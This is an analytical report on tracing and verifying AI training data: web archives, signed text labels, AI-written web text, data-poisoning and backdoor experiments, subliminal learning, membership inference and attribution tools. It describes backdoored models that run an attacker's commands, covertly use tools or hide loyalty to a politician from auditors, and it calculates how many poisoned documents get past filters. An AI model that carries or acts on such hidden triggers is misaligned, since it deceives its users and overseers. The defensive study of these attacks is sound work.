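Comparing a crawled page with copies in an independent archive can reveal a change of this kind. If the Internet Archive has years of copies of the gardener's page and the latest crawl shows something quite different, the developer has a reason to look more closely. The comparison also guards against false records by the crawler's operator, who would have to alter another organisation's copies as well. Storing a SHA-256 hash for every page in the August crawl would take only 68 gigabytes.

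Matching those hashes is harder. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 public web archives, each 39 times over 442 days. The archived pages should never have changed, but 88.45% of them produced more than one hash. About one in six of those gave a different hash every time.

Aturban and colleagues hashed each archived page as a browser displayed it, with its images and scripts, because most archives do not release the stored files. When a page's hash changed, the cause was usually something other than tampering. Archives add banners to pages and rewrite the links, scripts run differently on each visit, and the archive may substitute an image captured at another time. Common Crawl releases its stored files, which avoids this problem. But two archives rarely capture a page at the same moment,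 and a new advert or date is enough to change the hash. A developer checking one archive's copy against another's would have to compare the main text and decide how much difference to allow.

Many pages will have no second copy in another archive. Visokay and colleagues found that the least-linked 99% of domains hold about 70% of the pages with usable text. These domains include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Other archives probably cover such sites much less thoroughly than they cover national newspapers.

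### Trusting text that appears on many sites

For open crawls, NSA recommends trusting content only if it appears on many different websites, a consensus rule that Carlini and colleagues had suggested. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. Both documents use an image with its caption as the example. Neither reports a test of the rule, and it is harder to apply to text.

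Agreement between websites is good evidence only if the sites got their information independently, and a crawl does not record whether they did. Suppose a developer keeps only passages that appear on at least five domains. A news agency's story passes if 300 newspapers carry it, although all the copies come from one newsroom and repeat any mistake it made. An article that an attacker posts on ten cheap domains also passes. A gardener's page fails if nobody has copied it.

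The developer could instead check whether sources agree on the facts, whatever their wording. Five historians who give the same founding date in their own words are better evidence than one sentence pasted on five sites. But this requires software that can recognise the same claim in different words. An attacker can also ask a language model to write fifty versions of a false claim, which would look more independent than honest copies of a news story.

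Removing duplicates, as the NSA guidance recommends, also makes origin harder to establish because it deletes copies that the consensus rule relies on. Developers can avoid this by counting before they remove duplicates and storing the result with the surviving copy. They need to count domains rather than copies, because many duplicates may be the same page captured in different months. Even a domain count can mislead, since one person may own dozens of domains.

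The rule should work best against a narrow attack on a well-covered subject, such as a false date on one hijacked page about a famous battle. A single site may be the only source for local news or specialist advice, so a developer who applied the rule strictly would lose much of what makes the web useful for training.

### Signed labels for text

Content credentials attach a signature to the text itself, so a reader does not have to rely on the web address. C2PA's specification now offers three ways to do this, and the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. A web page can hold the signed manifest in its HTML or link to it. A structured file, such as source code, can hold it in a comment. Plain text can hold it in invisible characters.

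*Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes the invisible version. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which can modify the character before them but display nothing themselves. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the software can replace each byte of the manifest with one selector. The label survives copying and pasting, but most selectors take up four bytes in the usual encoding, so a 5,000-byte manifest would add nearly 20,000 bytes to the gardener's 6,000 bytes of text. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, the specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

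Like any other signature, a label that reaches a developer intact does not prove that the signer wrote the article, since the signer may have copied it or asked a model to write it. C2PA also supports trusted timestamps, which prove that a text existed by a certain time. These could help developers remove duplicates by showing which of several copies was signed first.

Provenance labels will often be lost before the text reaches a training set. Extraction tools strip the code from web pages, including any manifest inside it, and a cleaning program may delete the invisible characters that carry a label. Someone who steals the text can also remove the label on purpose. Publishers can keep manifests in a separate repository, but this helps only if the developer looks there and the text still matches. Most genuine pages have no label, so a missing label is not a sign of forgery.

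### Text written by models

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, going back to January 2019, and ran two detectors that look for patterns typical of AI writing. They then corrected the totals for detector errors, using pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors flag human writing and labelled collections of AI text to measure how often they miss AI writing.

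That figure covers both old and new pages, but the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also looked separately at pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best figure for the newest text comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, which ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and grouped the results by publication date.

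| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9%, mostly AI-written |

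AI models probably generate between a third and a half of new English web text, with the higher figure applying to articles. The AI-generated share of articles measured by Graphite has been level since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the share across all pages had sped up to 8.1 percentage points a year. These results can both be right, because the share across all pages keeps rising as new pages are added.

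The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, without correcting for text it missed. They also seem to have set a stricter threshold, since they flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues did correct for missed text, which makes their estimate the better guide to the total, but it depends heavily on how well the labelled examples represent AI text on the web.

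Even a perfect total would not identify the source of a single page. Open Pangram sorts English text into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, but does not name a model. People who paste a chatbot's answer into a web page rarely record which chatbot wrote it, and the crawl record has no field for it. Leftover markers sometimes identify the model, as the ChatGPT markers in some llms.txt files do, but most people remove such traces or never produce them. In other languages the detector often misses AI text, and it detected only 36% of the AI-written examples in Visokay and colleagues' multilingual test.

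Authorship is also becoming harder to define, because many articles now mix human and AI writing, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). If the gardener writes some notes, a model turns them into an article and the gardener corrects two mistakes, a detector may label the page AI-generated even though every fact in it came from the gardener, and the same label would apply to a page that a spammer produced without reading it.

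A developer can record which model wrote its own synthetic data, but not which model wrote the AI text it collects from web crawls. Older crawls partly avoid this problem because almost nothing captured before 2022 came from a language model, but newer crawls don't avoid it. Working back from Visokay and colleagues' growth rate gives an AI-text share of about 11% in January 2025, just after the last crawl used for Olmo 3. Filtering may have raised or lowered that share in the final training mix.

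Knowing the author's name may not settle a text's origin either. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when they wrote. Unlike the prize's organisers, a developer with billions of anonymous pages cannot question whoever wrote them.

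## Experiments on harmful data that passes provenance and content checks

A developer who cannot identify who wrote a web page could judge the page by its contents instead. Researchers have tested how well this works by planting harmful text in their own training sets and studying the resulting models. They found that a model can learn hidden behaviour from a very small amount of text, and that some harmful data gets past filters even when their designers know exactly what to look for.

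In most of these experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, which is behaviour a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. They add the harmful text before training starts, so hashes taken when the files arrived would still match.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

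The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

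The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect.

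Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the fine-tuning data included 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. A poisoned Pythia model also scored within one percentage point of the original on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

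People who quote the figure of 250 often leave out the limits of these results. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and users would soon notice it. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the number NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, and nobody has shown that the figure stays constant up to that size.

It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. In their discussion, they treat survival through post-training as an open question, but they report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive it.

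### Later experiments with other behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a backdoor survives post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

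The attack survived, and with a trigger that could appear in a user's ordinary request, it worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string that an attacker would have to insert, it worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. The team counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. If the attack were equally likely to work on every prompt, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure.

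Those models read roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That was still ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but they were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar in the two studies. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run, and results varied considerably between runs. With the full set of poisoned documents, one run reached 20.0% while the average of three was 10.5%.

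Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of examples matters, though the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent use a software tool covertly, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used fewer than 900 examples to train a model to repeat a fixed phrase after a trigger. Training it to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views, took a file of about 60,000 conversations.

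| Study | Hidden behaviour | Planted examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Lamerton and Roger | A fixed phrase | 896 | Worked every time |
| *SilentCall* | Covert use of a tool | About 1,000 | Often worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command (rare trigger) | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
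| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to one politician | About 60,000 | Worked in about 70% of conversations |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show reliably how the amount of data needed changes with a backdoor's complexity. But the table does suggest that the figure of 250 is a poor estimate for the kinds of backdoor that would worry a government most.

Some kinds of harm depend on the share of data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general damage to a model's predictions instead of a backdoor, and found that the damage grew with the poisoned share. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden liking for a chosen person or institution. This effect also depended on the share of altered examples rather than their number.

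Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite after post-training, in models trained to favour one company over a rival. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect after clean instruction training, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a rule tied to a trigger, which could explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two in the same models.

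Post-training data carries its own risk. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), reports that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### What these numbers ask of a filter

Suppose an attacker places M harmful documents where a developer will collect them, and the developer's filter catches a share r. On average M(1 − r) documents survive. An attacker who needs k survivors must therefore place

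M = k / (1 − r).

| Share caught by the filter | Documents needed for 250 to survive | Tokens, at 1,680 per document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 420,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 4.2 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 4.2 billion |

These are averages, so an attacker who places exactly 250,000 documents against a 99.9% filter has only an even chance of getting at least 250 through. Placing about 277,000 would raise the chance to 95%.

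A developer can also use the formula to calculate how good the filter must be. If an attacker can place a million documents, the filter must catch more than 99.975% of them to leave fewer than 250. A cautious developer would aim to leave fewer than 100, which requires catching more than 99.99%, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250.

Banerjee and Aarne apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens. They calculate that an attacker facing a 99.9% filter would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. This is again 250,000 documents, at an assumed 1,150 tokens each. With the 1,680 tokens per document that Souly and colleagues report, the total would be 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%.

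This correction matters less than their assumption that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiments. The percentage also makes the attack look easier than it is, because it is tiny only relative to an enormous hypothetical dataset. The attacker still has to place a quarter of a million documents without anyone noticing.

Ordinary filters already remove much of what an attacker might plant, though not because they detect the harm. Graf and colleagues simulated harmful comments on web pages and passed the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Only 5.5% of the pages survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so the filters were mostly rejecting the kind of page that has comments. After allowing for pages that accept no comments and for comments lost during text extraction, the team estimated a planted comment's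 overall chance of reaching the training set at about 0.13%. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.

Rewriting web pages with a model filters them further. In the same study, it removed the signal from the less natural kinds of planted text, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. A developer who relies on rephrasing to clean its data would therefore keep much of the propaganda.

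A serious weakness of the formula is that r describes a filter's success against one particular kind of text. A filter might catch 99.9% of the examples its designers tried and none of the ones an attacker has tested against a copy of it. In that case M equals k, and 250 documents are enough. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known harmful samples to check that a filter still works. This would reveal a sabotaged filter, but it would measure r only for attacks the developer has already thought of.

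Filters also discard harmless documents. Banerjee and Aarne count this loss as zero in their estimate, though they acknowledge that it would not be. If 250,000 of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web data were harmful, a filter that caught 99.9% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag almost 10 million documents, of which about one in 40 would be harmful. A developer could delete all the flagged documents and lose only a thousandth of its data, but it could not have people read them all. The loss would matter more if the false alarms fell mainly on one useful kind of document, such as honest articles about computer security.

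Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences against their attack, which uses altered datasets. None reliably stopped it, even when the defender knew how the attack worked.

More conspicuous examples are easier to find. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate 100 conversations at each of three levels of dilution. Planted examples made up five of the seven conversations rated most worrying at 12.5% poison, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%. The monitor raised two false alarms each time while the number of planted examples fell, which could explain the declining share, though these counts are tiny. If the monitor caught 40% of harmful documents and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag about 194 million documents in a web dataset with 250 harmful ones, and only 100 of those flagged would be harmful. Such a monitor is far more useful for a post-training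 set of a few thousand conversations than for a web crawl.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

Some data can change a model's behaviour even though nothing in it refers to that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their design with two small open models:

1. The researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love cats." This version is the teacher.
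2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continue a list of numbers.
3. They remove any answer that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it names a cat.

The student often picks up the teacher's preference for an animal, though it receives only numbers from the teacher. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students also acquired backdoors this way.

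The effect depends heavily on which model wrote the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. When researchers trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the base model has weights θ, and the teacher's weights are θ + δ. For a given input, the outputs of the two models differ by approximately Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A student that starts at θ and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference will change its weights in proportion to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

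δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the input is about, the step never takes the student further from the teacher's direction, and usually takes it closer. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee.

Real experiments are more complicated because the student sees only sampled text, and the teacher may have been given different instructions rather than different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that such instructions act much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector.

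Researchers dispute how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to a model. If that is right, developers who adjust all of a model's weights may face less risk. The results on OpenAI's models cannot show whether LoRA is the cause, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

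The same file can be harmless to one model and change the behaviour of another, and nobody could discover this by reading the file. A developer would need to know which model wrote it and whether that model shares a base with the one in training. The model's name alone is not enough, because the teacher in these experiments was often an ordinary model with one extra instruction, which is another reason to record the prompt.

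The risk is probably greatest in post-training. Pretraining usually starts from random weights that no earlier model shares, but developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a closely related model. Banerjee and Aarne advise special caution with text generated by the model being trained. Avoiding text from related models would not remove the risk entirely, because the data that Draganov and colleagues altered also influenced models from unrelated families.

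Researchers have developed ways to detect subliminal learning since Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of none. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes recent methods that pick out the affected part of a dataset, or that look for a signal in the average of a model's internal responses to the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify the trait from changes in the student's weights, without access to the data. Researchers developed these methods on traits they had planted themselves, so it is not yet known how well the methods would work against a careful attacker.

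### From the laboratory to real attacks

None of these experiments can show how often anyone poisons a real training set. The researchers choose the behaviour, put the text straight into the data and know the trigger when they test the model. A real attacker would have to get the text collected, guess how the developer trains its models, and then reach the finished model with the trigger. A real defender would not know there was a trigger to look for. The experiments therefore leave out difficulties that both attackers and defenders would face, and they cannot show which side the omissions favour.

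Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes grading evidence by whether it comes from a controlled demonstration, an observation of a real product or a confirmed incident, without assuming that a success rate from one experiment applies to another. The figure of 190,000 pages above does make that assumption, because it combines a survival rate for short comments with a number of documents that Souly and colleagues measured using much longer texts. It is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the effort rather than a forecast.

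Matsuoka looked for a public case in which a hidden rule spread through many AI agents and a later trigger caused widespread destruction, and found none up to August 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor could go unreported.

### Using provenance and inspection together

Provenance helps most when nobody can recognise the harmful text. A developer who learns that a contractor was compromised can remove everything the contractor supplied without working out which examples are dangerous. The datasets that got past Draganov and colleagues' filters could be removed in the same way. In their main experiments, a single model wrote every altered answer, so a record of the source would have identified the whole set. They recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the finished model.

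Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that defenders have a strong advantage if they keep a record of all training data that nobody can secretly alter. They can filter the data before training and search it again if a later test raises suspicion. The note says leading AI companies probably do not do this yet. It is a self-described rough research note with no experiments behind it, but its reasoning holds up because investigators can only examine data that someone has kept.

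Provenance records help much less against text from strangers. If someone posts a harmful comment under a newspaper article, the record shows the newspaper's address, and a rule that trusts reputable sites lets the comment in. AI-written web pages pose the same problem because their records don't show which model wrote them. In both cases the developer can judge the text only by its contents, and even an imperfect filter means an attacker must place more text.

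Inspecting the data may also work better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger tested their disloyal models with five kinds of prompt designed to draw out secrets. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew which situations would trigger the behaviour. The monitor that read the training conversations picked out some of the planted ones without any such information.

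Finding a single harmful example is much more useful if the developer has kept good provenance records. Suppose a monitor flags one conversation in a post-training set of 50,000, and the record shows that it came in a batch of 400 from one account. A reviewer can read the other 399 in a few days and check what else the account submitted. Without the record, the reviewer can only search for similar wording, which would find little if an attacker had worded each example differently.

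## How well a model's behaviour can be traced back to its data

An investigator who wants to know which training data caused a model's strange answer sometimes has only the finished model to work from. The investigator may have to ask whether a particular document was in the training set, whether the answer matches any training text, and whether a document caused the behaviour. These questions can have different answers. A document in the training set may have no noticeable effect on the model, and the model may repeat a sentence that appears on 500 sites without any one of them being responsible. In subliminal learning, training on lists of numbers passed a preference for cats from one model to another, although no training text matched the behaviour.

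### Testing whether a document was in the training set

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the basic problem of determining, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. Outsiders need such tests when a developer will neither show them the data nor provide cryptographic proof of what data a training run used.

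A model usually predicts text slightly better after training on it. The simplest test therefore computes the average log-probability of a document d with T tokens:

L(d) = (1/T) × [log p(x1) + log p(x2 | x1) + … + log p(xT | x1 … xT−1)].

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a two-token text has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its score is (−0.69 − 1.39)/2 = −1.04. The tester declares that a text was in the training set if its score is above some threshold.

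Clichés score well whether or not the model trained on them, so the score mostly measures how predictable a text is. A tester can correct for this by subtracting the document's score under a reference model that did not train on it:

R(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d).

Many early results looked better than they were because researchers compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents published afterwards. A test could succeed by detecting differences in topic or date. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which classifiers that did not use the model beat the published tests on several of these benchmarks.

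Their own experiment removed those differences. They repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, using the same data in the same order. To that data they added one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The documents in each pair were matched by source, length and difficulty. The Allen Institute's original run, which lacked these documents, served as the reference.

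The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents, where the model was trained once on one document and never on the other. Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more likely on average. Among tests that used no reference model, average log-probability ranked the training document above one outside the training data 51.9% of the time, and the best test did so 56.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Reference models improved the results, especially if they closely resembled the target model.

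| Reference model | Chance of ranking a training document above an outside one | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the training stage | 60.3% | 87 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 74.5% | 14 |
| Official run with the same order | 76.7% | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the test was of little use for judging individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents, it caught only 3.8% of the training documents. If one in 500 candidate documents were in the training set, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Some kinds of text were easier to detect, and with a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site.

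The test works much better on a collection of documents because small differences add up. With thirteen pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false-positive rate. But an investigator would need an equally well-matched outside document for each document in the collection, which few real cases provide.

Repetition also makes detection easier. For scientific papers, the share caught at the 1% threshold rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

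The test can give false positives for documents that resemble the training data. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues kept out of training still gained 0.042 in average log-probability, because the model had trained on similar papers. Papers in the training set gained only 0.023 more. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag close neighbours of training samples, which makes it hard to identify exactly which sample the developer used.

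The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership tests are markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. The tests may therefore be most useful for small, curated datasets.

### Proving use with planted markers

A publisher who relies on a membership test in court has to show the test's false-positive rate, which is the probability that it would flag a model even if the developer had trained the model without the publisher's document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this is impossible for ordinary documents and closed models. To measure the rate, the publisher would have to train models without the document, which requires the developer's data and methods, and a lot of money.

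Substitutes don't solve the problem. Newer articles differ from older ones in ways that affect the score. An author's comparison of a published chapter with an unpublished draft is also unreliable, because reviewers quote the chapter and fans discuss it online. A model could therefore predict the chapter better than the draft without having trained on the chapter itself.

This objection is weaker for open models, since Banaei and colleagues could use a public run as their reference, but few publishers will sue over a model with such complete records.

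Random markers avoid the need for a reference model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article:

1. The publisher draws the number at random and prints it in the article before any developer collects the page.
2. Once the model is released, the publisher measures how well it predicts that number in its place in the article.
3. The publisher does the same for the other possible numbers and ranks them all.

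If the number never influenced the training data, it is no more likely to rank near the top than any other number. With N possible numbers, the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k/N. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the chance that it ranks in the top thousand is at most one in a million. This holds however the developer trained the model and whatever else was in the data.

Comparing the real number with a random sample of alternatives is enough, and is faster than checking a billion numbers. With 9,999 alternatives, a model that wasn't trained on the article has at most a 0.1% chance of ranking the real number in the top ten. A publisher who tests 1,000 articles this way should expect about one false alarm, and has to allow for that before accusing anyone.

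The calculation is valid only if the number was drawn at random. A model may assign a high probability to a number such as 123456789 without having seen the article, so the publisher needs evidence of how it chose the number, such as a witnessed draw. The publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

A failed test proves little, because the extraction program may have dropped the number or the model may not have learned it from one exposure. A successful test shows that the number reached the training data, but not how, since anyone who copied the article may have copied the number too. A publisher could give each licensee a different number to find out whose copy the developer used.

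Markers could have settled part of the dispute over DeepSeek R1. If Pliny had placed randomly drawn strings in the GitHub files and kept proof that they were drawn at random, anyone could have tested R1's public weights for them. If the model had assigned those strings a higher probability than nearly all others drawn the same way, that would have been strong evidence that the files were in its training data, though not that they weakened its safety training.

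Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. Publishers can watermark their text with a random statistical pattern and later test the model for it. They can also get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would almost never happen by chance.

### Matching outputs to training text

An investigator who has the training data can search it for an output's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool the Allen Institute built for this. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

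The search is fast because the institute sorted the data in advance. Its index lists the stretches of text that run from each possible starting point to the end, in dictionary order. "The cat sat" would give "cat sat", "sat" and "the cat sat". Any phrase in the data must begin one of these entries, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving the list. A trillion entries need about 40 halvings. If the full phrase is absent, the neighbouring entries show how much of it appears. To save space, the index stores each entry's starting position, not its text.

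When a user asks about a response, OLMoTrace takes five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. A 458-token response would keep 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
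5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the response.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps, which account for most of the computation, took about 4.5 seconds per response. GPT-4o rated the top document as relevant in 63% of cases, and its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's.

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a matching document as the cause of an output. In one example, the model outputs the claim that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displays web pages containing the same words. The model would almost certainly have learned this even if any one of those pages had been missing.

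In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on text that included leaked maths problems, then searched for the leaks with AirRep, a tool that compares texts by learned similarity. AirRep found 90% of the leaked problems the model had memorised and 94% of those it had not, so its success at finding copies had little to do with whether the model had learned from them.

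Exact matching can also miss a source if the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Each new name broke the match, leaving only short fragments that many files shared.

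### Estimating what caused a behaviour

The most direct way to test whether a document caused a behaviour is to train the model again without it. Nobody can do this for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula, called an influence function. For a training document z and an output q, it is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

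- L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient for the training document, or how much the loss changes as each weight changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how those gradients themselves change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move.
- ∇L(q)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output.

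The formula assumes that training has reached a perfect minimum, where the gradients of all n documents sum to zero. Removing a document z shifts that minimum, changing the weights by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the output's loss gives the predicted rise in that loss. Researchers drop the 1/n because it is the same for every document. A high score means that removing the document should make the output less likely.

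Real training rarely meets these conditions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of H makes the calculation possible but changes what the formula estimates.

Size is another obstacle, since a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. GradSim omits the Hessian and compares only gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its Hessian with two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC refines this approximation. TrackStar shrinks the gradients by multiplying them by random matrices, which roughly preserves the angles between the gradients.

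Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed the gradients further and applied the method to Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. The stored gradients took up about 1.4 terabytes, and scoring 1,000 outputs took 14 minutes. Retraining a model of this size was impractical, so they trained it for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the output became more likely. The gain was about twice that of an earlier method. This shows that the examples can teach the behaviour, but not that the model originally learned it from them.

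### Checking the estimates by retraining

For smaller models, researchers can test an attribution method's predictions by retraining. They retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different random part of the data each time, and record the loss on a chosen output. They then check how well the method predicted the ranking of the retrained models by that loss. A score of 1 means the predicted ranking was perfect, and 0 means it had no relationship to the actual ranking.

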